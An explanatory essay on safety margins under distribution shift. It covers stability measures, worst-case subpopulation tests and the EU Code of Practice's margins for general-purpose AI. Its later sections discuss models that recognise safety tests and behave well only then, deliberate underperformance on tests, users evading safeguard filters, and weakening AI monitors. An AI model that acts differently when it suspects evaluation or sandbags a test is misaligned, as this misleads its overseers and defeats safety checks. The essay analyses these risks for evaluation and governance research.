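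Medical researchers have long used similar reasoning. As Namkoong and colleagues point out, the finding that smoking causes lung cancer was credible because only an unrealistically strong hidden factor could have explained it away.

### Finding the smallest harmful shift

The method measures the size of a shift by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If case $z$ has probability $P(z)$ in testing and $Q(z)$ in use, the divergence is

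$$D(Q\|P) = \sum_z Q(z)\,\ln\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}.$$

The ratio $Q(z)/P(z)$ is how many times more common the case is in use than in testing, and the sum averages the logarithm of this ratio over the cases in use. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and infinite if use includes any kind of case that had probability zero in testing.

Let $R$ be the cost of a case, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and let $y$ be the highest acceptable average cost. Stability is the smallest divergence of any distribution that reaches the limit:

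$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q\{D(Q\|P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y\}.$$

Searching through every possible distribution sounds hopeless, but the problem reduces to a search for one number, $\lambda$:

$$I_y(P) = \sup_\lambda\{\lambda y - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]\}.$$

To see why, write $L(z)$ for the ratio $Q(z)/P(z)$. We minimise the average of $L\ln L$ while keeping the average of $L$ at 1 and raising the average of $L R$ to $y$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln L = \lambda R + \text{constant}$, so the worst shift multiplies the probability of each case by an amount proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$. Cases with higher $R$ get more weight because making them more common raises the average with the least divergence. The weight rises smoothly with $R$, since concentrating it on the few worst cases would make the divergence very large. Averaging $\ln L$ over the shifted cases then gives $\lambda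 y - \ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]$.

### A limit of 10% errors

For a classifier with a test error rate of $p$, the formula becomes

$$I_y = y\ln\frac{y}{p} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-p}.$$

With a limit of 10% and a test error rate of 5%, stability is $0.1\ln 2 + 0.9\ln(0.90/0.95)$, or about 0.021. With a test error rate of 2%, it is about 0.084.

| Test error rate | Safety margin (points) | Stability | Increase in errors at the limit |
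|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.021 | 2 times |
| 3% | 7 | 0.053 | 3.3 times |
| 2% | 8 | 0.084 | 5 times |
| 1% | 9 | 0.144 | 10 times |
| 0% | 10 | Infinite | – |

Under total variation distance, the smallest harmful shifts for the first and third classifiers would be 0.05 and 0.08, the same as their safety margins. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends more on relative changes. Errors must become five times as common for the error rate to rise from 2% to 10%, so 3 extra points of margin quadruple the stability. A 5-point margin between 45% and 50% gives a stability of only 0.005.

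Stability also bounds the probability that a classifier's error rate reaches the limit by chance, without any shift. Over $m$ independent cases, this probability is at most $e^{-mI_y}$. For 200 cases, the bound is about 1 in 60 for the classifier with 5% errors and 1 in 21 million for the one with 2%.

But these numbers aren't probabilities that a harmful shift will happen, and 0.084 doesn't mean that 8.4% of cases can change. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put a closely related measure on a scale from 0 to 1 by taking $e^{-I}$, where values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough to change a statistical finding. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, although they say the threshold should depend on the shift one expects. The two classifiers score 0.98 and 0.92 on this scale. With a limit of 10%, a classifier would have to make no more than about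 one error in 4,300 cases to score 0.6 or lower, so this threshold, which was meant for statistical findings, is of little use for setting a margin here.

The more stable of two classifiers can still fail first. Suppose the classifier with 2% errors misreads every image from old scanners and no others, while the other misreads 5% of images from any scanner. If old scanners go from 2% to 12% of images and nothing else changes, the first classifier's error rate rises to 12% and the second's stays at 5%. This shift has a size of 0.120, which is more than either classifier's stability. No shift smaller than a classifier's stability can break the limit, but a larger one may or may not. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which is about detecting harmful shifts in tables of data, also distinguishes large shifts from harmful ones, after experiments on income and hospital readmission data in which the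 shifts were benign.

### Telling equally accurate models apart

If all a developer knows is whether the model got each test case right, stability depends only on the test error rate and the limit, so it ranks models in the same order as their test scores do. To learn more, the developer has to look at which kinds of cases the model gets wrong.

Suppose two classifiers both misread 5% of X-rays. One has the same error rate in every group of patients. The other misreads 25% of X-rays in a group that makes up 20% of patients, and none elsewhere. If only the mix of groups can change, the first classifier's error rate can never reach 10%, so its stability is infinite. The second classifier's error rate reaches 10% when the difficult group grows to 40% of patients, and its stability is 0.105.

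Namkoong and colleagues used this approach on the US National Health Interview Survey. They imagined an analyst in 2015 training models to predict, from 396 facts about a low-income person, whether that person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. In the stability calculation, only the distribution of a few core characteristics could shift, including sex, education, working hours, enrolment in Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and the number of home visits by health professionals. The distribution of everything else stayed fixed among people who shared those characteristics, much as Shifty assumes. Nobody can observe the true error rate for each kind of person, so a second model estimated it.

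The limit was an error rate of 44%, about three times the lowest test error.

| Model | Test error | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees built in sequence) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest (decision trees built separately) | 15.29% | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest error but also the lowest stability. Its stability was also the lowest at every other limit the researchers tried between 28% and 50%. When they applied the models to survey data from later years, up to 2018, LightGBM got substantially worse and the other two did not. It had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a lot. An analyst choosing by test error alone would have picked LightGBM. If the researchers had counted only right and wrong answers, the stabilities would have been 0.244, 0.240 and 0.234, and LightGBM would have ranked as the most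 stable.

The finer ranking was less useful. Logistic regression scored clearly higher on stability than the random forest, but the two did about equally well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may still be too pessimistic for such close comparisons.

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) reports another case of underspecification, in which models trained on data from different sensors were indistinguishable in standard tests but disagreed systematically when conditions changed over time. Measuring stability can expose this problem before release only if the developer varies the right characteristics.

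The other experiment compared three policies for a queue with one server and three types of job. A job's cost grew with the square of the time it spent in the system, and some types cost more than others. The first policy was a neural network that had learned from a simulator. The second was a simple rule. It multiplies the rate at which each type's waiting cost is rising by the speed at which the server can handle that type, then serves the type with the highest result. The third served jobs in order of arrival. Over 100,000 simulated runs, the average cost was 1,869 for the neural network, 1,904 for the simple rule and 2,337 for order of arrival.

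Namkoong and colleagues set the limit at about twice the neural network's average cost. The simple rule had a stability of 0.236, the network 0.225 and serving in order of arrival 0.108. The gap between the rule and the network is small at this limit but widens at higher ones. The researchers then simulated five changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals or a gradual slowdown in service. The rule was considerably more robust than the network, even though nobody had updated it for the changed service speeds.

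### Why stability is hard to estimate

The formula for stability contains the average of $e^{\lambda R}$, which a few very costly cases can dominate. Suppose costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance of a cost above $r$ is $e^{-r}$. With a limit of 4, the right $\lambda$ is 0.75. Cases that cost more than 10 then contribute 8% of the average, although only about one case in 22,000 costs that much. A test set of 5,000 cases has an 80% chance of containing no such case.

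If the test set misses high-loss cases, the average is too low. The formula subtracts the logarithm of this average, so it overestimates stability, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. If no test case has a loss as large as the limit, the estimate is infinite. For example, a classifier with a true error rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of making no mistakes on 50 test cases, and it would then appear to withstand any shift.

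For costs with this kind of distribution, Namkoong and colleagues show that the estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ as long as the limit is below about twice the average cost. Above that, it shrinks more slowly. With a limit of four times the average, it shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four. They also prove that no other way of analysing the same data can avoid the slowdown. The problem is worse when very high costs are less likely, because a test set then contains even fewer of them.

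This is awkward for safety margins, because a large margin puts the limit far from current performance. The uncertainty is considerable even for simple error counts. If a classifier makes 20 errors in 1,000 test cases, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. Its stability could then be anywhere from 0.13 down to 0.05, and a cautious developer would use the lower value.

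### Fixing the size of the shift instead

In the more usual method, *distributionally robust* evaluation, the user instead chooses how large a shift to allow, and the method estimates the highest average loss that any shift of that size could cause. Both methods describe the same curve of worst average loss against size of shift. Stability is the size of shift at which the curve reaches the loss limit.

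Some assumption about the shift is unavoidable. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, observe that a model can hardly handle every kind of shift at once, even among reasonable ones. Few people could say whether to prepare for a divergence of 0.02 or 0.08. Stability measures how large a divergence the margin can absorb, so nobody has to choose the number in advance, but somebody still has to judge whether a result of 0.08 is enough. That judgement matters more when deciding whether to release a model than when comparing two.

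Measuring a shift by the size of a subpopulation makes the choice easier. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a model's average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data:

$$W_\alpha = \sup\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}] : Q \text{ is a subpopulation with a share of at least } \alpha\}.$$

The user decides which characteristics can define a subpopulation but doesn't have to list the groups. This helps when a model performs worst on people who share a combination of characteristics, such as a certain age and race. For the X-ray classifier with all its errors in one group, $W_{0.2}$ is 25%, because the worst fifth of patients is exactly that group.

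Li and colleagues also start from an acceptable loss, as stability does, and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst subpopulation still meets it. For the same classifier and a limit of 10%, that $\alpha$ is 50%. Any half of the patients has an error rate of at most 10%, but some smaller subpopulations exceed it. A hospital can compare the 50% with the sizes of its own patient groups, which it can't easily do with a stability of 0.105.

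One experiment applied the method to four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images from 2013 or earlier, all four were about 60% accurate, and a model called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. The worst-case test favoured a different model, based on CLIP, which was first trained on 400 million captioned pictures. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was 56% accurate and the others 51% to 53%. On later images from Africa, where every model did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others 31% to 33%. The test therefore identified the best model using only old images, but that model still lost 5 points overall and was wrong about most of the African images.

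In a second test, on predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients, linear regression did about as well as more complicated models, even on small subpopulations. But for all the models, the loss on the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average. A safety margin on average loss would have to allow for an increase that large to cover a clinic whose patients all came from that 5%.

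*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that a high loss in one group may partly reflect cases that are harder for any model. In its experiments, no method of training for the worst case or for better results in each group consistently beat ordinary training on everyone's data.

An earlier version of the subpopulation test can hold some features fixed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, applied it to a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients. They let doctors' test-ordering habits vary while keeping patients' demographics and the rate of sepsis the same. At the hospital that supplied the data, 11% of patients got a particular laboratory test, and at a second hospital 23% did. Within the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation in which 23% got the test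 contained 39% of patients. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was about the same as its actual accuracy at the second hospital, and only slightly below its accuracy at the first.

Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind this estimate contains an error and that the method doesn't remove the bias it is meant to remove. The match at the second hospital is some evidence that the estimate was good enough in this case, but it is a single comparison. The method also showed that the model did worse where doctors tested patients widely instead of selectively, so wide testing is a condition to watch for.

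### Cases missing from the data

None of these methods can assess a kind of case that the data don't contain. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department, so emergency department data can't show how a model would perform there. Stability has this problem by definition, because any new kind of case makes the divergence infinite. If images from a new scanner make up one case in 1,000, they can raise the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet the shift counts as infinitely large. A complete switch to the new scanner could be disastrous, and it counts as infinitely large too. A finite stability therefore gives no guarantee for either shift.

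Namkoong and colleagues reply that this matters little in practice, because the method works with costs, and it is often natural to assume that any level of cost could occur. For example, a new kind of job in a queue may cause a delay of a familiar length. This assumption makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't tell a developer how high the costs of new cases will be or how many to expect.

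Real shifts often combine several changes. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a test that represents only one source of shift can misjudge performance when another is also present. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) extend stability evaluation to cover two sources together, changes in how often different kinds of cases occur and corruption of the inputs, such as measurement errors.

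Their measure looks for the cheapest combination of the two that raises the average loss to the limit. Changing a case's features from $\hat x$ to $x$ and its weight from 1 to $w$ costs

$$\theta_1\, w\,\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \theta_2\,(w\ln w - w + 1)_+ .$$

$\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set how heavily each kind of change is penalized. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, inputs can't change, and the measure reduces to the 2022 version of stability. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, only the inputs can change. For a classifier with 5% errors and a limit of 10%, the lowest-penalty corruption then alters the 5% of cases that need the smallest change to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When both are finite, the worst shift usually combines both kinds of change, and an input that never appeared in the data no longer carries an infinite penalty.

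Blanchet and colleagues used the measure to compare ways of training small neural networks to predict income, public health insurance and deaths from COVID-19. Networks trained on deliberately altered inputs were the most stable against corruption, while those trained with extra weight on high-loss cases were the most stable against changes in the population. A developer who tested for only one kind of change could therefore choose the wrong training method for the other.

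They also let only one feature change at a time, to find which features a model depended on too much. The income models were unusually sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. The neural network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Training the network on altered values of the American Indian feature alone improved accuracy for that group more than training it on altered values of all the racial features.

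The user now has to choose two penalties and a way of measuring distance between inputs, and each choice affects the result. It is not obvious, for example, whether a ten-year error in someone's age is larger than a two-year error in their education. The measure also assigns an infinite penalty to any change in a case's correct answer, so it does not cover changes in how cases are labeled. If a hospital adopted a new definition of sepsis, for instance, the same patient with the same record could go from healthy to ill.

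## The European Union's safety margin for general-purpose AI models

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also have to decide how large a change a model should withstand. Since 2025, many of them have signed an EU code that requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. The code covers *general-purpose* models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of tasks. Its safety rules apply only to the few models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

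These rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Every provider (the company that puts a model on the market) must assess at least four risks: that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it helps someone carry out large cyberattacks, that it manipulates people on a large scale, and that humans lose the ability to direct it or shut it down.

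### What providers must do

Under Measure 4.1, the provider divides each of these risks into tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, a tier might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The provider then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

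When making that judgement, the provider must include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty. First, the sources of risk may change, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment. Second, the assessment may contain errors. Testers may fail to get the best performance out of a model, which the Code calls "under-elicitation", and similar assessments may have been wrong in the past. Third, the safeguards may fail, since users may get around them or switch them off.

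The Code contains no number or formula for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, through best practice or something more advanced. Providers may also express their risk estimates in words. If a provider rates a risk "moderate" and its limit is "high", the margin is one step on a scale, and nobody can tell whether three months of progress would raise the risk to "high".

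If a model comes too close to a limit, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risk again before going ahead. The same applies if the risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. A wider margin therefore often means that stronger safeguards start earlier.

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to report the details of its margins to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Others can then check later whether conditions have changed, as they can with the range of population shares that a user of Shifty declares. The AI Office gets the full report, except for anything that national security law protects. Any published version is only a summary, from which the provider may remove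 sensitive commercial information.

A provider must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. If the provider itself changes a model in a way that undermines the case for release, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

A second margin applies when a provider seeks exemption from some duties by arguing that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Risk could rise gradually over a long series of such comparisons, just as losses can add up over repeated policy updates that each tolerate some loss. The Code limits this by requiring the older model to have passed a full assessment. But a model that was on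 the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without one, unless there are other reasons to doubt its safety.

### Legal status and enforcement

The Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind it. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. According to the Code itself, adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

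The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For models already on the market, enforcement starts later, in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

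Checking a margin requires people who can repeat or criticise a provider's tests. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### A limit that a capability must stay below

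Here the provider worries that a dangerous capability will rise above a limit after release, whereas a clinic worries that a model's accuracy will fall below a minimum. The basic rule therefore applies with the signs reversed. If a capability must stay below $L$ in use and could exceed the test result by at most $D$, the test result must be below $L - D$.

The *time horizon* of a model gives an example with real numbers. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At that rate, $t$ months of progress multiply the horizon by

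$$2^{t/3.6}.$$

For three months this is $2^{0.833}$, or about 1.8. Because the growth is multiplicative, the margin is better expressed as a safety factor than as a difference. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical limit of 40 hours.

| Progress to allow for | Safety factor | Highest acceptable test result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 13 hours |
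| 12 months | 10.1 | 4 hours |

The best public models have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. That is well below the 40-hour limit, but such a model would fail with a three-month allowance, because at METR's rate of growth, time horizons would reach 40 hours in only two months.

The trend compares successive models, though, and a finished model doesn't improve by itself. It becomes more capable when someone trains it further, connects it to better tools or gives it more computing time for each task. The factor of 1.8 is most relevant to a provider that tests a model midway through development and keeps working on it. It is probably too large for a released model, because many of the gains in METR's trend come from training new models. Measuring how much older models gained after release would give a better figure.

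The pace of improvement can also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Doubling the rate of exponential growth squares the safety factor needed for a given period. For example, if the doubling time for time horizons fell from 7.2 months to 3.6, the safety factor for a three-month period would rise from 1.33 to 1.33 squared, or 1.78.

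### Errors in the assessment

The second part of the Code's margin, for errors in the assessment, can be larger than the part for growth. METR times people on each task, and those times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That would put the three-month factor between about 1.7 and 1.9.

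The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, equivalent to 1.3 to 2 months of progress. If the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress. To cover both this error and three months of growth, a provider would need a factor of $1.78 \times 2.3$, or 4.1, which would lower the highest acceptable test result from 22 hours to just under 10.

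Part of that error may cancel if the provider set the 40-hour limit by testing an earlier model on the same tasks, because wrong human times would distort the limit and the new result in much the same way. But if the 40 hours represent an actual amount of skilled work, such as the work needed for a cyberattack, the full correction applies.

Equal factors also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A safety factor of 1.8 would give little protection if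 the limit were 20 minutes, because a small improvement could take a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

The choice of a 50% success rate also affects the limit. An attacker who can recognise a success and try again doesn't need a model that works half the time. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A limit on the 50% horizon is too lenient for such a task, so the provider should base the limit on a lower success rate before adding any margin.

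### Safeguards that fail

Safeguards need a different calculation, because they can fail suddenly. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, so 1% get through. If users learn to evade it and it stops only 95%, five times as many get through, and a safety factor of 5 would cover the change. But if somebody publishes a method that defeats the filter completely, 100 times as many get through.

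A filter alone could hardly provide a reserve of that size. The provider could add a second safeguard that doesn't fail for the same reasons, or show that the model would be acceptable without the filter. The Code helps by requiring the provider's report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability. If a model passes only because of its safeguards, the provider's margin is an estimate of how well they will hold up against people trying to break them. Past failure rates are a poor guide to that, since an attacker can choose the weakest point.

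### What companies have put in writing

Company frameworks have mostly specified numbers for when to test again rather than for the margin itself. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new full assessment if a model had become notably more capable or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. It defined notably more capable as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 used "alert thresholds", test results set low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

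An alert threshold is a safety margin in the engineers' sense, but the framework didn't fix how far below the dangerous level it should be. Anthropic's numbers imply a margin but aren't margins themselves. If a company tests every six months, the margin at each test has to cover any gain in capability before the next. At METR's current rate, six months of progress would multiply the time horizon by 3.2. Better use of an existing model should bring a smaller gain, but an outsider can't work out from the fourfold increase or the six months how much smaller the company assumed it would be.

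Outside reviewers can see more, but they can't always publish it. METR had unusually good access for its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

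The size of a safety margin depends on evidence such as how fast a company's unreleased models are improving. Under the Code, the AI Office should receive the evidence behind a provider's decision even when the public doesn't.

### Who should choose the size

Providers have some good arguments for choosing the margin themselves. They know their models and tests best, and the four named risks have no common unit in which a regulator could set one number. A fixed number would also soon be out of date. If the Code had required a margin of 30 minutes, that would have been about half the leading time horizon in March 2025, which was about an hour, but only 2% of a 27-hour horizon. A fixed factor would have stayed adequate for longer, but one based on the slower pace of progress in 2025 would now be too small.

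AI regulators also lack a permitted failure rate like the one used to derive the braking aid's margin in aviation. No authority has published an acceptable yearly probability that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Without that figure, a numerical margin in the Code might have appeared to have more scientific support than it did.

A provider that chooses a smaller margin can release its model sooner or with fewer safeguards. The provider also chooses the tiers and most of the tests, so the size of the margin alone is little evidence of how cautious it is. For example, a company with a limit of 80 hours and a safety factor of 3 would accept a test result of up to about 27 hours. A company with a limit of 30 hours and a factor of 1.2 would accept only up to 25 hours, even though its safety factor is much smaller.

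The Code's definition of "appropriate" only partly solves this. It refers to best practice, which the glossary defines as what providers of these models accept among themselves. A small margin would therefore be best practice if every provider used one. The AI Office could still object that it wasn't suitable for the purpose, but couldn't point to an example of a larger one.

Martino Lena (2026) makes this criticism more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

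That seems a better next step than a number fixed by law, but for margins it should go further. A provider could state its limit, test and margin in figures before running the test, as the developers of IDx-DR did with their minimums. It could also compare the pre-release assessment of each of its earlier models with the highest capability that anyone later got out of the model. Under the Code, the margin should already reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Ten such comparisons would be a small sample, but they would show how far assessments of dangerous capabilities had been off, much as the rebuilt ImageNet test showed how far image classifiers' accuracy fell on new images. A provider whose models had twice turned out to be 2.5 times as capable as it first measured would have trouble defending a factor of 1.2.

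This practice could also matter outside Europe if it spreads. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may indicate which norms will shape global expectations for frontier AI.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these margins depend on a model behaving much the same in a test as in use, but recent models can often distinguish between the two. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that a model that detects a test may change its answers to match what the testers hope to see rather than what an ordinary user would get. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal that a model is being tested.

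The UK government tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for *alignment*, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

To see what this could do to a margin, take a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves in half of all other cases. If it recognises 96% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is $0.04 \times 0.5$, or 2%. In real use, where it never suspects a test, the rate is 50%. The safety factor needed is 25. In general, if the model recognises a share $r$ of tests, the factor is

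$$\frac{1}{1-r},$$

which is 100 at 99% and has no upper limit as $r$ approaches 1. A model that recognised every test would have a measured rate of zero however badly it behaved elsewhere.

The total variation bound leads to the same conclusion. If a model can tell test cases from real ones with accuracy $a$ on an equal mix of the two, the total variation distance between their distributions is at least $2a - 1$. At 90% accuracy that is 0.8, so the bound would allow a rate of misbehaviour to rise by 80 percentage points. At 100% it would allow any change. No fixed margin is known to limit the difference in behaviour for a model that can tell the two apart.

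The 96% figure doesn't show that Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it suspected a test. A model may consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. It may also have the same suspicion during real work, in which case its good behaviour would carry over. Evaluators need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and whether its actions change when it does.

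They could discard the cases in which the model mentioned a test, but only 40 out of 1,000 cases would remain. If the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. This approach also assumes that the model's written reasoning reveals every suspicion of a test, and that the remaining cases resemble real ones.

The Code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated among the sources of risk, and its definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately performing worse on it. The Code also requires monitoring after release, which doesn't depend on a test looking real. A common method is to have one AI model review the actions and written reasoning of another. But the AI Security Institute found in pre-release tests that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. A provider that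 relies on monitoring because its tests have become less trustworthy therefore needs a safety margin for the monitor too.

### Certifying many requirements at once

Good behaviour is also harder to define than a time horizon, because it consists of many requirements. A self-driving car has to stop fully at stop signs, avoid rare hazards and keep its passengers comfortable. If a developer averages these requirements into one score, slightly smoother driving on wide roads can outweigh a dangerous response to a rare hazard. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose giving each requirement its own limit and testing a random sample of the requirements.

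In this framework, a requirement consists of a loss between 0 and 1, a distribution of examples on which to measure it, and the highest acceptable average loss, $\tau$. The tester draws $n$ requirements at random, with probabilities set by a separate distribution, and measures the model on $k$ fresh examples of each. The tester accepts the model only if its average loss is within the limit on every requirement drawn.

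The user chooses three numbers. They are the permitted error rate $\delta$, a tolerance $\gamma$, and the largest share $\varepsilon$ of requirements that the model may violate by more than $\gamma$. The test then needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

To prove this, suppose a model's true loss on some requirement exceeds $\tau + \gamma$. It can pass only if its measured loss is too low by at least $\gamma$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most $e^{-2k\gamma^2}$, which is at most one half for this $k$. If the model's true loss exceeds $\tau + \gamma$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all requirements, it has at least an $\varepsilon/2$ chance of failing each random draw. The chance that it passes all $n$ draws is then at most $(1-\varepsilon/2)^n \le e^{-n\varepsilon/2}$, which is at most $\delta$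 for this $n$.

With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the tester needs 600 requirements with 139 examples each, or 83,400 examples in total. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.02 raises the total to about 520,000. These totals are manageable because the tester doesn't have to judge each requirement correctly, and a 50% chance of catching each serious violation is enough when hundreds of requirements are drawn.

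Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the model may exceed the limit without the certificate being wrong, so it works in the opposite direction from a safety margin. A user can turn it into a safety margin by testing against $\tau - \gamma$ instead of $\tau$. For example, if the model may fail in 10% of cases and $\gamma$ is 0.05, the model has to stay within 5% in the test. A model that passes is then certified to exceed the real limit of 10% on at most 1% of requirements.

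That stricter test is hard to pass because one unlucky result among the 600 requirements is enough to reject the model. With 139 examples per requirement, a limit of 5% allows at most six failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% on every requirement would pass all 600 about 72% of the time. A model with a true rate of 2% would almost never pass, even though a rate of 10% would be acceptable. Using more examples per requirement would reject fewer good models, but it would cost more.

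The certificate assumes that the developer finished the model before the tester drew the requirements. If the model fails and the developer repairs it, a retest needs new requirements, for the same reason that a Seldonian algorithm tests one candidate on reserved data. The requirements must also be drawn independently from a distribution that reflects what people want. A thousand slightly different versions of one requirement could omit another entirely. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test.

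If a developer has 10,000 equally likely requirements, a certificate with a share of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows the model to violate 100 of them to any degree. One of those 100 could be the requirement to refuse to help with a biological weapon, so the developer should test a requirement like that separately every time.

The test examples must also represent the situations that matter in use. A model that detects that it is being tested could meet all 600 requirements during the test and violate them afterwards. The calculation would still be correct, but only for the model's behaviour during the test, and drawing more requirements of the same kind wouldn't change that.
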